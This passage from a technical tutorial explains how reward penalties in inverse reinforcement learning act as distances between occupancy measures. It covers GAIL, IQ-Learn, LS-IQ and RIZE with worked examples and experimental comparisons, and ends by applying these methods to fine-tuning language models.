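| Weight vector of length at most 1 | weights that are small overall | the policy matches the expert, but the weights need not reflect its motives |
| Non-negative weights that add up to 1 | features that are never harmful, in some proportion | a feature with the wrong sign can make the learner worse than the expert |
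| Absolute values, or a Laplace prior | few non-zero entries | minor motives disappear, and units can decide which motive remains |
| Squared length, or a Gaussian prior | small entries spread over many features | large rewards shrink, and irrelevant features keep some weight |
| Squared length with a growing margin | small weights that separate the demonstration from very different routes | an expert's less frequent choices can look worthless |
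| Beta prior | states that are either nearly worthless or nearly ideal | the search stops at a local optimum |
| Gaussian process prior | similar rewards for states with similar features | sharp boundaries blur, and the search stops at a local optimum |
| Squared changes in slope | a reward that changes steadily over time | sudden changes blur, and states off the trajectories remain unconstrained |

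## What a reward penalty does to the learned policy

A penalty on the reward also changes the policy that a learner gets by optimising that reward. Suppose a learner solves the penalised problem for a reward and then finds the soft-optimal policy for it. Ho and Ermon proved that this policy minimises

−βH(π) + ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π),

where ψ* is the convex conjugate of the penalty:

ψ*(x) = max over r of [ r · x − ψ(r) ].

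Here ψ includes the strength λ. (In Ho and Ermon's cost notation, the difference is ρ_π − ρ_E.)

The inner product r · (ρ_E − ρ_π) is the expert's return minus the learner's under the reward r. The conjugate is therefore the maximum, over all rewards, of this difference minus the reward's penalty. It measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the expert's, and the penalty determines which differences count.

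Let x be the difference in how often the expert and learner visit a state-action pair. With the penalty (λ/2)r², the reward that maximises rx − (λ/2)r² is r = x/λ, and the maximum is x²/(2λ). If x = 0.1, the pair adds 0.05 to the objective when λ = 0.1 and 0.5 when λ = 0.01. A weak penalty permits large rewards, so even small differences in behaviour can add a lot to the objective the learner minimises.

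### The proof

The proof uses the game between a reward player and a policy player, with the payoff

L(ρ, r) = r · (ρ_E − ρ) − βH(ρ) − ψ(r).

The policy player chooses an occupancy measure ρ instead of a policy because, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes, the problem is generally not convex in the policy. In the two-state example, never leaving the left state earns 0, and moving right at once earns 17. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives the coin-toss policy, which earns 15.45. Averaging their occupancy measures gives 5 for staying on the left, 0.5 for moving and 4.5 for staying on the right, which earns 8.5, halfway between the two. The policy with this occupancy measure leaves the left state with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1 in 11.

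L is strictly convex in ρ because the entropy is strictly concave in ρ and the rest of L is linear in ρ. For a fixed ρ, L is a linear function of r minus a convex one, so it is concave in r.

These properties, together with the fact that the set of occupancy measures is convex and bounded, allow the maximum and minimum to change places:

max_r min_ρ L(ρ, r) = min_ρ max_r L(ρ, r).

The left-hand side is the penalised IRL problem. On the right-hand side, the maximum over r is −βH(ρ) + ψ*(ρ_E − ρ), by the definition of the conjugate. Minimising this over ρ is the direct problem, which does not involve a reward.

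Both routes lead to the same policy, though equal values alone do not prove this. Let r̃ be the learned reward and ρ_A the solution of the direct problem. Because the values are equal, ρ_A and r̃ form a saddle point, so ρ_A minimises L(ρ, r̃) over ρ. The soft-optimal policy for r̃ minimises the same function. Since that function is strictly convex in ρ, it has at most one minimiser, so the two policies are identical.

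This last step depends on the entropy term. In the one-step task where the expert chose A eight times, B twice and C never, the hard version had to give A and B the same reward. Without entropy or a penalty, the solution to the direct problem is to choose A 80% of the time and B 20%, but an agent that optimises the learned reward could choose B every time and earn just as much.

Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, extend the theorem to other concave policy regularisers and to a way of counting visits that gives later states more weight. Under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9, a visit at step 50 counts only 0.5% as much as one at the start, so a learner can come close to the expert's occupancy measure while behaving differently later on. Jarboui and Perchet prove that the learned reward and policy are still in equilibrium if the extra weights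 fall geometrically over time.

### Rewards and policies from neural networks

The exchange of maximum and minimum can fail if the set of allowed rewards is not convex. Suppose an expert chooses A and B equally often, β = 1, and the only allowed rewards are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both score −1.13, and the soft-optimal policy for either one chooses the higher-reward action 88% of the time. The direct problem evaluates the learner on whichever reward is worse for it, so its solution chooses each action half the time and has a value of −0.69. Allowing mixtures of the two rewards adds (0, 0), and both approaches then give the 50% policy and a value of −0.69.

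Neural networks have this problem because a network of a given size can often compute each of two functions but not their average. Making the penalty convex does not help, because the set of available rewards is still not convex. Policy networks can have the same problem, since their occupancy measures need not form a convex set.

Existing guarantees avoid the difficulty by restricting the reward, the policy or both. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) proves that the saddle point is unique for a strongly convex penalty, but assumes the learner can use every possible reward and policy. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows more general function classes but still needs the reward class to be convex. Its algorithm also returns a mixture of all the policies from training, from which the agent picks one at random before each episode. This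 averages the policies' occupancy measures, as in the two-state example, whereas averaging action probabilities or network parameters would not.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, analyse a reward network with one very wide hidden layer. They show that, for a fixed policy, the unpenalised objective is concave in the network's parameters up to an error proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of hidden units. They describe the need for a sufficiently wide network as a limitation, and their experiments used networks with two hidden layers of only 64 units each.

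### Penalties and their distances

The table gives the conjugate for several penalties. The last column applies each one to the three-action task with one feature per action, where the expert's action frequencies are (0.8, 0.2, 0) and the learner's are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

| Penalty or limit on the reward | Resulting measure of mismatch | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| none, or a constant | zero for identical occupancy measures, otherwise infinite | infinite |
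| λ Σ \|r\| | zero if no entry differs by more than λ, otherwise infinite | 0 if λ is at least 0.1 |
| (λ/2) Σ r² | squared distance between occupancy measures, divided by 2λ | 0.01/λ |
| weight vector of length at most 1 | distance between expected feature totals | 0.14 |
| non-negative weights that add up to 1 | the learner's largest shortfall on any one feature | 0.1 |
| every reward between −R and R | R times the sum of absolute differences | 0.2R |
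| reward changes by at most K per unit of distance | K times the Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.1K if actions are 1 apart |
| Ho and Ermon's data-dependent penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence, minus a constant | 0.073 before subtracting the constant |

Without a penalty, the reward on any entry where the learner's behaviour differs from the demonstrations can grow without limit, which makes the value infinite. The unpenalised learner therefore has to match the demonstrations exactly.

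With an absolute-value penalty, the learner gets the most random policy whose occupancy measure is within λ of the expert's in every entry. With λ = 0.1 in the three-action task, A needs a probability of at least 0.7 and C can have at most 0.1. The most random policy within these limits is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The Laplace prior with b = 1 gave the same policy for ten demonstrations. The reward of B was exactly zero there because B's probability is strictly inside its permitted range.

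With limits on feature weights, the measured distance between learner and expert leaves out any difference that the features do not record. Suppose B and C share a single feature, "not A". A learner that chooses A 80% of the time and C 20% of the time then matches the expert's feature totals. With a small entropy weight, the learner would divide the 20% equally between B and C. If the true reward of C were −100, choosing C would lower the learner's true reward by an average of 10 per choice, even though the measured distance is close to zero. Ho and Ermon conclude more generally that a restricted set of rewards fails when it contains no reward that explains the expert well.

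Garg and colleagues list the distances for bounded and smooth rewards. Half the sum of absolute differences is the total variation distance. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance over which visits would have to move to turn one occupancy measure into the other. It suits continuous tasks, where a robot arm that stops a millimetre from the demonstrated position has almost matched it. A squared distance over separate entries would treat the two positions as unrelated. (For total variation, Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances, researchers often rescale occupancy measures to add up to 1.)

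### Ten demonstrations with a squared penalty

For the penalty (λ/2) Σ r², the learned reward has a simple relation to the learned policy. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

r = (ρ_E − ρ_π) / λ.

Each reward is proportional to the remaining difference between the expert's and the learner's visits. In the three-action task with β = 1, the reward is r = (p_E − π)/λ, where p_E = (0.8, 0.2, 0), and π must also be the soft-optimal policy for r. Solving both conditions together gives the following results.

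| λ | r_A | r_B | r_C | Probabilities of A, B and C | Fit to the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.68 | 0.30 | −1.99 | 0.783, 0.197, 0.020 | −0.520 |
| 0.1 | 1.06 | −0.12 | −0.94 | 0.694, 0.212, 0.094 | −0.602 |
| 1 | 0.34 | −0.09 | −0.25 | 0.455, 0.294, 0.251 | −0.874 |

The row for λ = 0.1 repeats the earlier result for a Gaussian prior with σ = 1, because ten demonstrations divide the prior's weight by ten. We can also use this row to check the theorem numerically. The fit minus the penalty is −0.602 − 0.101 = −0.704, after rounding. In the direct problem, the negative entropy is −0.805 and the squared distance is 0.0202. Dividing the squared distance by 2λ = 0.2 gives 0.101, and adding this to the negative entropy again gives −0.704.

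C now has a finite reward at every λ, and this reward falls only slowly as the penalty weakens. At λ = 0.001 it is −3.2, and C still has a probability of 0.3%. The difference between r_A and r_B is 0.44 at λ = 1, 1.18 at λ = 0.1 and 1.38 at λ = 0.01, approaching the unpenalised value of ln 4, or 1.39.

At λ = 0.1, B's reward is slightly negative, even though the expert chose B in two of ten demonstrations. The reward's sign depends only on whether the learner chooses B more or less often than the expert did, and it is negative here because the learner chooses B slightly more often (21.2% against 20%). The negative reward is therefore not evidence that the expert disliked B. Only differences between rewards affect the choice of action, and B's reward is still higher than C's.

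*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the general form of this relation, in which the slope of the penalty equals ρ_E − ρ_π, to study how errors in the policy affect the reward. It assumes that the learner matches the expert exactly at the saddle point. With a squared penalty, an exact match would make every reward zero. If there is also an entropy term, the optimal policy for a zero reward chooses actions uniformly at random, so the assumption is wrong unless the expert does the same.

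A corrected version of its result still holds if policy error means the distance from the saddle-point policy. For the squared penalty, the error in the reward is then the error in the occupancy measure divided by λ. An error of 0.01 in an action's probability shifts that action's reward by 1 when λ = 0.01 and by 0.01 when λ = 1.

The definition of the conjugate also limits the learner's loss under rewards other than the learned one. For any reward r,

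J(r, π_E) − J(r, π) ≤ ψ(r) + ψ*(ρ_E − ρ_π).

With λ = 0.1 and a true reward of (1, 0, −1), the learner earns 0.20 less than the demonstrations, and the bound is also about 0.20. If the true reward is (0, 0, −100), the learner earns 9.4 less, and the bound is about 500. The guarantee is therefore strong only if the true reward is simple by the chosen measure. For a hard limit on the reward, ψ(r) is zero for every allowed reward, so the distance alone bounds the loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise note that if the true reward belongs to the learner's reward class, the learner can perform well without reproducing the expert's whole distribution of trajectories.

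### The effect of changing β and λ together

The direct problem explains why only the product λβ matters to the policy under a squared penalty. The learner minimises

−βH(π) + |ρ_E − ρ_π|² / (2λ).

Multiplying by λ does not change the solution and gives

−λβH(π) + ½ |ρ_E − ρ_π|².

A value of λ therefore says little about how closely a policy follows the demonstrations unless β is also known.

With an absolute-value penalty, by contrast, λ alone sets the tolerance for each entry, so changing β rescales the rewards but leaves the policy the same.

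Without an entropy term, the penalty gives the learner no reason to move away from the demonstrations. An exact match gives the smallest possible distance for every penalty in the table except the one with non-negative weights, which allows the learner to beat the expert. A learner with an unrestricted policy would therefore copy any sample that it can reproduce, including the zero for C, however strong the squared penalty. The squared penalty would then reduce the learned reward to zero, so a second agent could not recover the policy from it. In this example, the penalty and the entropy term together protect against overfitting. The penalty deters the reward player from choosing the reward that an exact match would require, and the entropy term determines what the learner does instead.

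### A penalty derived from a classifier

Hard limits on feature weights are easy to optimise but can miss important differences, while exact matching is impractical in large environments. Ho and Ermon designed a penalty that allows any positive reward and depends on the expert's data. In terms of rewards, it is

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E(s, a) [ r(s, a) − log(1 − e^(−r(s, a))) ],

or infinity if any reward is zero or negative. The expression in square brackets is 2.45 for a reward of 0.1 and 3.05 for a reward of 3. Its minimum is 1.39, at a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty thus discourages both very small and very large rewards on pairs that the expert visits. Pairs outside the demonstrations have a weight of zero and add nothing.

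To find the conjugate, consider one state-action pair at a time. The quantity to maximise is

(ρ_E − ρ_π) r − ρ_E [ r − log(1 − e^(−r)) ] = −ρ_π r + ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)).

Now write D = e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. The expression becomes

ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D).

This is the standard log score for a classifier that sees a state-action pair and estimates the probability D that it came from the learner and not the expert. The best estimate is D = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). Substituting it and adding up over all pairs gives

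Σ [ ρ_π log(ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E)) + ρ_E log(ρ_E / (ρ_π + ρ_E)) ].

Let m be the average of the two occupancy measures, (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2. The sum then equals

Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π / m) + Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E / m) − 2 log 2 / (1 − γ).

The first two terms are the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Ho and Ermon define without the factor of ½. The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect the policy. Minimising the conjugate therefore makes the learner's behaviour as hard as possible to distinguish from the expert's.

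For the learner with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the best classifier outputs 0.47 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. The corresponding rewards, −log D, are 0.76, 0.69 and 0, which push the learner towards A and away from C. At the saddle point with β = 1, the policy is (0.50, 0.31, 0.19) and the rewards are 0.96, 0.49 and 0. C gets the lowest possible reward because it never appears in the demonstrations, and the penalty does not raise it.

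The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only for identical distributions. Ho and Ermon regard this as an advantage over limits on feature weights, since it makes exact imitation possible. With no entropy term and an unrestricted policy, however, the learner would also reproduce every chance pattern in a small sample. In practice, unlike with no penalty, the loss from a mismatch is finite and a policy network can reduce it gradually. Any smoothing between similar states then has to come from the networks or from stopping training early.

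Ho and Ermon prove that other decreasing convex classification losses lead to penalties in the same way. The resulting distances are f-divergences, each of which averages some function of the ratio between two distributions. One of these, the chi-squared divergence, also results from a penalty that averages squared rewards over the expert's data. *LS-IQ* (2023) averages over the learner's data as well. Garg and colleagues compared four divergences on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, using one demonstration and ten random seeds. Jensen–Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared performed similarly, and Kullback–Leibler did worse. On this evidence, from one simple task, the choice of f-divergence matters less than the choice between exact matching and matching a few fixed features.

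### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a policy network and a classifier network against each other. It takes its name from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by training an image generator against a classifier of real and generated images. GAIL repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the trajectories.
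2. Adjust the classifier by one gradient step so that it better separates the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's.
3. Improve the policy with −log D as the reward. A method called trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how much the policy can change at once, so that noisy estimates do not ruin it.

The learner never solves a full reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward. This saves computation, but the final classifier may be useless as a reward function. If the policy matches the expert exactly, the best classifier outputs ½ for every state-action pair they visit, so the reward is log 2 for all of these pairs. An agent trained from scratch on this reward would have no reason to prefer one of them over another. Ho and Ermon describe the classifier as a local cost function, meaning that it gives a direction for improving the current policy.

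Shao, Varakantham and Cheng (2024), in *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning*, extend GAIL to tasks where the expert must stay within a limit, such as a delivery vehicle's fuel supply. They assume the learner can measure fuel use but is not given the limit. Their objective keeps GAIL's Jensen–Shannon divergence but requires that the learner's expected fuel use not exceed the expert's. Matching the expert exactly would satisfy this condition, so the condition only helps when imitation is imperfect. In their experiments, leading imitation methods reproduced such constrained behaviour poorly.

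### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure run. They trained an expert for each task with its true reward, then recorded demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. The learners received 1 to 25 demonstrations, except on the humanoid task, which used 80 to 240.

The comparison included behavioural cloning and two methods that limit the feature weights. One limited the length of the weight vector, as Abbeel and Ng did, and the other required non-negative weights, as Syed and Schapire did. All policies had the same network architecture, and the three methods that interact with the environment had the same amount of interaction. The table shows average scores under the true reward.

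| Task and number of demonstrations | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Weights of length at most 1 | Non-negative weights | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper, 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker, 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant, 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Ant, 25 | −70 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
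| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |

GAIL had the best average in most settings and usually reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Its advantage was smaller on the three simplest tasks, where limiting the weight length did slightly better in four of twelve settings. These figures come from Ho and Ermon's detailed results, although they write that GAIL always beat the alternatives on those tasks.

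On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 observed quantities, both limits on feature weights produced policies worse than random actions for every number of demonstrations tested. A lack of data is unlikely to be the cause, since the length-limited method did worse with 25 demonstrations than with 4. The result fits Ho and Ermon's argument that a weighted sum of fixed features may be unable to express a reward that explains the expert's behaviour. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the learners matched the expert's features but still failed at the task, or failed to match the features. The limit is not always harmful, since the length-limited method equalled the expert on Hopper with only four demonstrations.

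GAIL's clearest failure was on Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored −67, compared with −43 for random actions, −11 for cloning and −4 for the expert. Adding an entropy term with a weight of 0.001 raised its score to −32, a statistically significant improvement, while a weight of 0.01 gave −47. Ho and Ermon used no entropy term on the other eight tasks, so those results test the classifier-based distance but not the theorem's combination of penalty and entropy.

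GAIL needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. On HalfCheetah, the smallest demonstration dataset contained about 200 state-action pairs, while training used 25 million (500 rounds of 50,000). The humanoid task used 75 million. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a policy trained with behavioural cloning to reduce this number.

Newer methods have outperformed GAIL when demonstrations are very scarce. Zhang and colleagues compared several algorithms on four of the same kinds of robot, using a single expert trajectory. GAIL reached 77% of the expert's score on Hopper and 64% on HalfCheetah, but only 19% on Walker and Ant. Their maximum likelihood method, which has no explicit reward penalty, reached between 83% and 99.5% on the four tasks. These averages cover only three random seeds, and the GAIL implementation used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from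 the original. The methods also differ in how they train the reward and policy, so the results do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

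## Squared penalties in current algorithms, from robots to language models

To avoid GAIL's drawbacks, several later algorithms do without its classifier. They learn one action-value function, work out the reward it implies, and penalise the square of that reward.

### One function for the reward and the policy

Garg and colleagues call their algorithm IQ-Learn. It takes the equation that defines the action value and solves it for the reward:

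r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This formula is the inverse Bellman operator. In the two-state example without entropy, moving right has an action value of 17 and the right-hand state has a value of 20, so the reward for moving is 17 − 0.9 × 20 = −1. With an entropy weight of 1, the formula stays the same, but V(s) becomes log Σ_a exp Q(s, a).

Every Q implies exactly one reward and every reward has exactly one Q, so a learner can search over action-value functions instead of rewards. Q also determines the soft-optimal policy, π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and the highest attainable return plus entropy is the average of V over the starting states. The penalised problem becomes

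maximise over Q: J(r_Q, π_E) − E[V(s₀)] − ψ(r_Q).

To score a reward, the learner no longer has to find the best policy by solving a reinforcement learning problem. The penalty applies to the reward implied by Q, not to Q itself. The two can differ greatly in size, since a reward of 2 at every step adds up to a value of 200 when γ is 0.99.

Garg and colleagues prove that this objective is concave in Q as long as the reward minus its penalty never falls when the reward rises. A squared penalty violates this condition when r is above 1/(2c), because r − cr² then falls as r rises. They show that the solution still lies in the region where the condition holds. With continuous actions, the sum inside V is intractable, so a second network has to approximate the policy.

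In this formulation, adding the same number to Q for every action in a state leaves the policy unchanged, but it raises the implied reward in that state and lowers the reward for reaching it. These different rewards fit the demonstrations equally well. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that the penalty alone selects one of them, and that the choice reflects a preference for small rewards rather than evidence about the true one.

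From a single demonstration on the simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, compared with 5,313 for the expert and 233 for GAIL. On the four-legged Ant, it scored 4,363, compared with 4,700 for the expert and 2,299 for GAIL.

A small test shows how IQ-Learn can outperform cloning. One action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the only demonstration visits the first. A cloned policy had no data for the second state and earned about half the available reward. IQ-Learn solved the task by learning that one action from the second state leads back to the demonstrated one.

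IQ-Learn's rewards also correlated with the true ones. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the correlation between learned and true total reward per episode was 0.99, compared with 0.90 for GAIL. On the video game Pong, its correlation was 0.67. Comparing totals per episode is a lenient test, though. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so any reward that is roughly constant while it stays upright would correlate well with the true total.

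### Whose data the penalty covers

In theory, IQ-Learn averages the squared reward over the expert's data only. Let E_E stand for an average over the expert's state-action pairs and E_π for an average over the learner's, with both occupancy measures rescaled to add up to 1. The penalty is c E_E[r²], where the constant c plays the role of λ. For one state-action pair, the reward player maximises

(ρ_E − ρ_π) r − c ρ_E r²,

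which gives

r = (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E) / (2c).

This reward cannot exceed 1/(2c), but it has no lower limit, because the ratio is huge when the learner often visits a pair that the expert almost never visits. The corresponding distance is the chi-squared divergence, Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π)²/ρ_E, divided by 4c, and it has no upper limit for the same reason.

*LS-IQ* reports that this penalty makes training unstable when actions are continuous. Garg and colleagues' own implementation for robots penalises the learner's data as well, which they mention in an appendix. *LS-IQ* works out what that change does. With an equal mixture of the two datasets, the penalty is (c/2)(E_E[r²] + E_π[r²]), and the reward player maximises

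(ρ_E − ρ_π) r − (c/2)(ρ_E + ρ_π) r².

Setting the slope to zero gives

r = (1/c) × (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the reward lies between −1/c and 1/c. The table compares the two formulas for action C in the one-step task, with c = 0.5 and a learner that chooses C 10% of the time.

| How often the expert chooses C | Reward of C, penalty on expert data | Reward of C, penalty on equal mixture |
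|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1 | −0.67 |
| 1% | −9 | −1.64 |
| 0.1% | −99 | −1.96 |
| never | no lower limit | −2 |

The last row also affects overfitting, because C never appears in the ten demonstrations. A penalty that covers only the expert's data leaves C unpenalised, so the reward of C falls to minus infinity, as it did with no penalty. With c = 0.5 and β = 1, this penalty pulls A and B closer together, and the learned policy chooses A 68% of the time, B 32% and C never. With the equal mixture, the rewards of A, B and C are 0.34, −0.35 and −2, and the policy chooses them 56.9%, 28.6% and 14.5% of the time.

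By the conjugate theorem, the mixture penalty also corresponds to a distance. It is 1/c times the chi-squared divergence between the expert's occupancy measure and the average of the expert's and the learner's. This distance is at most 1/c, which it reaches when the two never visit the same pair. (The main text of *LS-IQ* gives ½ as the upper limit of the divergence itself, but its appendix implies a limit of 1, as does the case of no overlap.)

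### Regression to fixed targets

Completing the square gives a second way to read the mixture penalty. The reward player's objective,

E_E[r] − E_π[r] − (c/2)(E_E[r²] + E_π[r²]),

is equal to

1/c − (c/2) ( E_E[(r − 1/c)²] + E_π[(r + 1/c)²] ).

Maximising it is therefore a least-squares regression with a target of 1/c on the expert's data and −1/c on the learner's. A state-action pair that both visit gets an average of the two targets, weighted by how often each visits it. With c = 0.5, an action that the expert chooses 80% of the time and the learner 70% of the time gets (0.8 × 2 − 0.7 × 2)/1.5, or about 0.13.

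Since the reward is Q(s, a) minus the discounted value of the next state, the regression pushes Q(s, a) towards 1/c + γV(s′) on expert data and −1/c + γV(s′) on learner data. These are the targets of ordinary Q-learning with a reward of 1/c for each expert step and −1/c for each learner step. The penalty constant c therefore sets the scale of the reward. As with the earlier squared penalty, the policy depends only on the product of c and the entropy weight.

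An older algorithm, soft Q imitation learning (SQIL), assigns a reward of 1 to expert data and 0 to learner data. *LS-IQ* shows that no mixture reproduces these rewards exactly. If expert data make up a share α of the mixture, the targets are 1/(2αc) for the expert and −1/(2(1 − α)c) for the learner, so the learner's target is always negative. It falls without limit as α approaches 1, which is another form of the expert-only penalty's instability.

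### A penalty that depends on the policy

Putting the learner's data into the penalty changes the policy player's problem. The payoff now contains −(c/2) E_π[r²], which the policy player can lower by visiting pairs with large rewards of either sign. The correct policy for a given reward r therefore maximises the return under

r + (c/2) r²

plus the entropy term, and is no longer soft-optimal for r itself. Within the bounds, this expression rises with r, so the correction does not change the order of two single rewards. It can change the order of two sequences. With c = 1 and no discounting, rewards of 1 and −1 add up to 0, the same as two rewards of 0. After the correction they add up to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the agent prefers the uneven sequence.

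IQ-Learn's implementation leaves this term out. *LS-IQ* adds it by training another value function, called a regularisation critic, that predicts the discounted sum of squared rewards. In the ten-demonstration example, omitting the term lowers the probability of C from 0.145 to 0.066, although C's reward is −2 in both cases.

On simulated robots, the additional critics made little difference. *LS-IQ* compared versions of its algorithm with the regularisation critic, with a separate critic for the entropy, and with neither, using ten random seeds and five demonstrations per task (100 for a simulated Atlas humanoid).

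A simpler change in *LS-IQ* improved performance much more. It replaces the Q-learning target on expert data with a constant. Q-learning normally computes this target from the network's own estimate of the next state's value, so an error in that estimate feeds into the next target. If every expert step earns 1/c forever, the discounted total is 1/(c(1 − γ)), and the network learns that value for every expert state-action pair.

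However, the constant target does not follow from the penalty. In the derivation, an expert pair has a reward of 1/c only if the learner never visits it, and the reward falls to 0 as the learner comes to visit it as often as the expert does. The constant target keeps the reward at its maximum throughout. *LS-IQ* acknowledges that this change biases the method towards expert data and has only an intuitive justification. The experiments are therefore better evidence for stable targets than for the exact form of the mixture penalty.

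The known bounds on the reward imply bounds on Q, so the algorithm can clip any target outside the possible range. On the humanoid, Q-values exploded in runs without clipping, and scores varied widely between seeds. With 1 to 25 demonstrations, the full algorithm matched or beat GAIL, IQ-Learn and SQIL. It performed about as well when the demonstrations contained only states, using a model trained on the learner's own experience to infer the expert's actions.

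### Episodes that end early

Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy if episodes go on forever, but it can if the agent is able to end them. When a walking robot falls, the simulator usually ends the episode, and many algorithms then treat all later rewards as zero. If the learned rewards are mostly negative, the agent learns to fall because zero is better than what it would get by continuing. This is called termination bias. If the rewards are all positive, as in GAIL, the agent has a reason to keep going even when the expert would finish, which is called survival bias.

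With c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, each of the learner's steps has a target reward of −2. An agent that keeps walking badly has a value near −2/(1 − 0.99) = −200, while one that falls at once gets −2, so training would favour falling over continued practice.

*LS-IQ* removes this advantage by treating the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and that keeps giving a reward. Its value is 1/(c(1 − γ)) if the expert reached it and −1/(c(1 − γ)) if the learner did. Falling now has a value of −200 as well. On the humanoid, all runs with this correction and clipped targets learned the task. Without the correction, the steps that led to a fall had average values between −2 and −6, and some runs failed. In those runs, the value of staying upright was close to or below the value of falling.

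The bias may also explain part of IQ-Learn's uneven results. In the comparison, one of its two variants did poorly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, which can fall over. Ant and HalfCheetah almost always run for a fixed number of steps, so the bias has little opportunity to affect their results.

### Targets that adapt

Fixed targets treat every task alike. *RIZE* replaces them with two numbers, t_E and t_π, that change during training, and uses the penalty

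c ( E_E[(r − t_E)²] + E_π[(r − t_π)²] ).

After each update of Q, the algorithm moves t_E towards the average reward on expert data and t_π towards the average reward on learner data. It also learns the whole distribution of returns for each action, although the policy still uses the mean.

Once the targets have caught up with the averages, the penalty equals c times the variance of the reward within the expert's data plus its variance within the learner's. By this measure, a reward is simple if it is nearly constant within each dataset, however large its values are. *RIZE* states that the rewards settle at a weighted average of the two targets, but this bounds them only relative to the targets. If the expert and the learner have no state-action pair in common, a reward of K on the expert's pairs and −K on the learner's has no penalty, however large K is. The guarantee is therefore weaker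 than the fixed interval from −1/c to 1/c. In practice, the rewards levelled off on HalfCheetah and Ant with ten demonstrations, as the learner came to behave like the expert.

*RIZE* compared its algorithm with IQ-Learn, LS-IQ and SQIL on four simulated robots, using three and ten demonstrations and five seeds. Only its algorithm reached the expert's level on the humanoid, and it did so with three demonstrations. The main comparison plots only the best 25% of episodes, so it shows what each method can achieve better than how reliably it does so. It is also surprising that the other methods failed, because Garg and colleagues reported near-expert scores for IQ-Learn on the humanoid from a single demonstration. Implementation and tuning can evidently affect scores as much as the choice of penalty does.

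An ablation on Ant is more informative about the targets themselves. With three demonstrations, adaptive targets on both datasets worked best. Adapting only the expert's target and holding the learner's at zero worked better than the reverse, but neither version consistently reached the expert's level, and both got worse as training went on.

### Text generation as a decision problem

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added, so transitions are deterministic. Developers usually fine-tune a model on example responses by maximum likelihood. This is called supervised fine-tuning, and it is behavioural cloning.

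Under deterministic transitions, IRL without a penalty has the same solutions as maximum likelihood, so anything that IRL adds to fine-tuning must come from limits on the reward. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write IQ-Learn in a form that makes this visible. The learner minimises

E_E [ −log π(a | s) + λ ( log π(a | s) + V(s) − γV(s′) )² ].

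The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The expression in the large brackets is the implied reward, because Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). Setting λ to zero gives back supervised fine-tuning.

The second term would have no effect on the policy if each prompt in the dataset had only one response and the model could choose V separately for every text. Suppose a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, and γ is 1. If V is log 8 before the first token, log 4 before the second and 0 at the end, both implied rewards are zero. The same construction works for any response and any probabilities. The term's effect in a real model must therefore come from using one network to compute the values and probabilities for all texts, since that network cannot set each value freely.

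Wulfmeier and colleagues nevertheless found some benefit when they fine-tuned T5 models (250 million to 3 billion parameters) and PaLM 2 models on summarisation, translation and school mathematics. Compared with maximum likelihood, IQ-Learn improved task performance slightly and the variety of responses by more. When they trained on small subsets of the summarisation dataset, maximum likelihood overfitted badly and IQ-Learn did not. An entropy bonus alone did not give the same protection.

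They also tested whether the implied rewards measure quality. The table gives the rank correlation between a response's total reward and a standard score for the task. For this test, 10% of the training data came from the model's own responses.

| Task | IQ-Learn reward | Maximum-likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (overlap with a reference summary) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation (overlap with a reference translation) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
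| School mathematics (correct final answer) | 0.17 | −0.02 |

The model's own responses were important for consistent correlations, which fits the argument for penalising learner data as well as expert data. The reward was least informative in mathematics, where the score depends only on the final number. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this narrow target is harder to learn from whole solutions.

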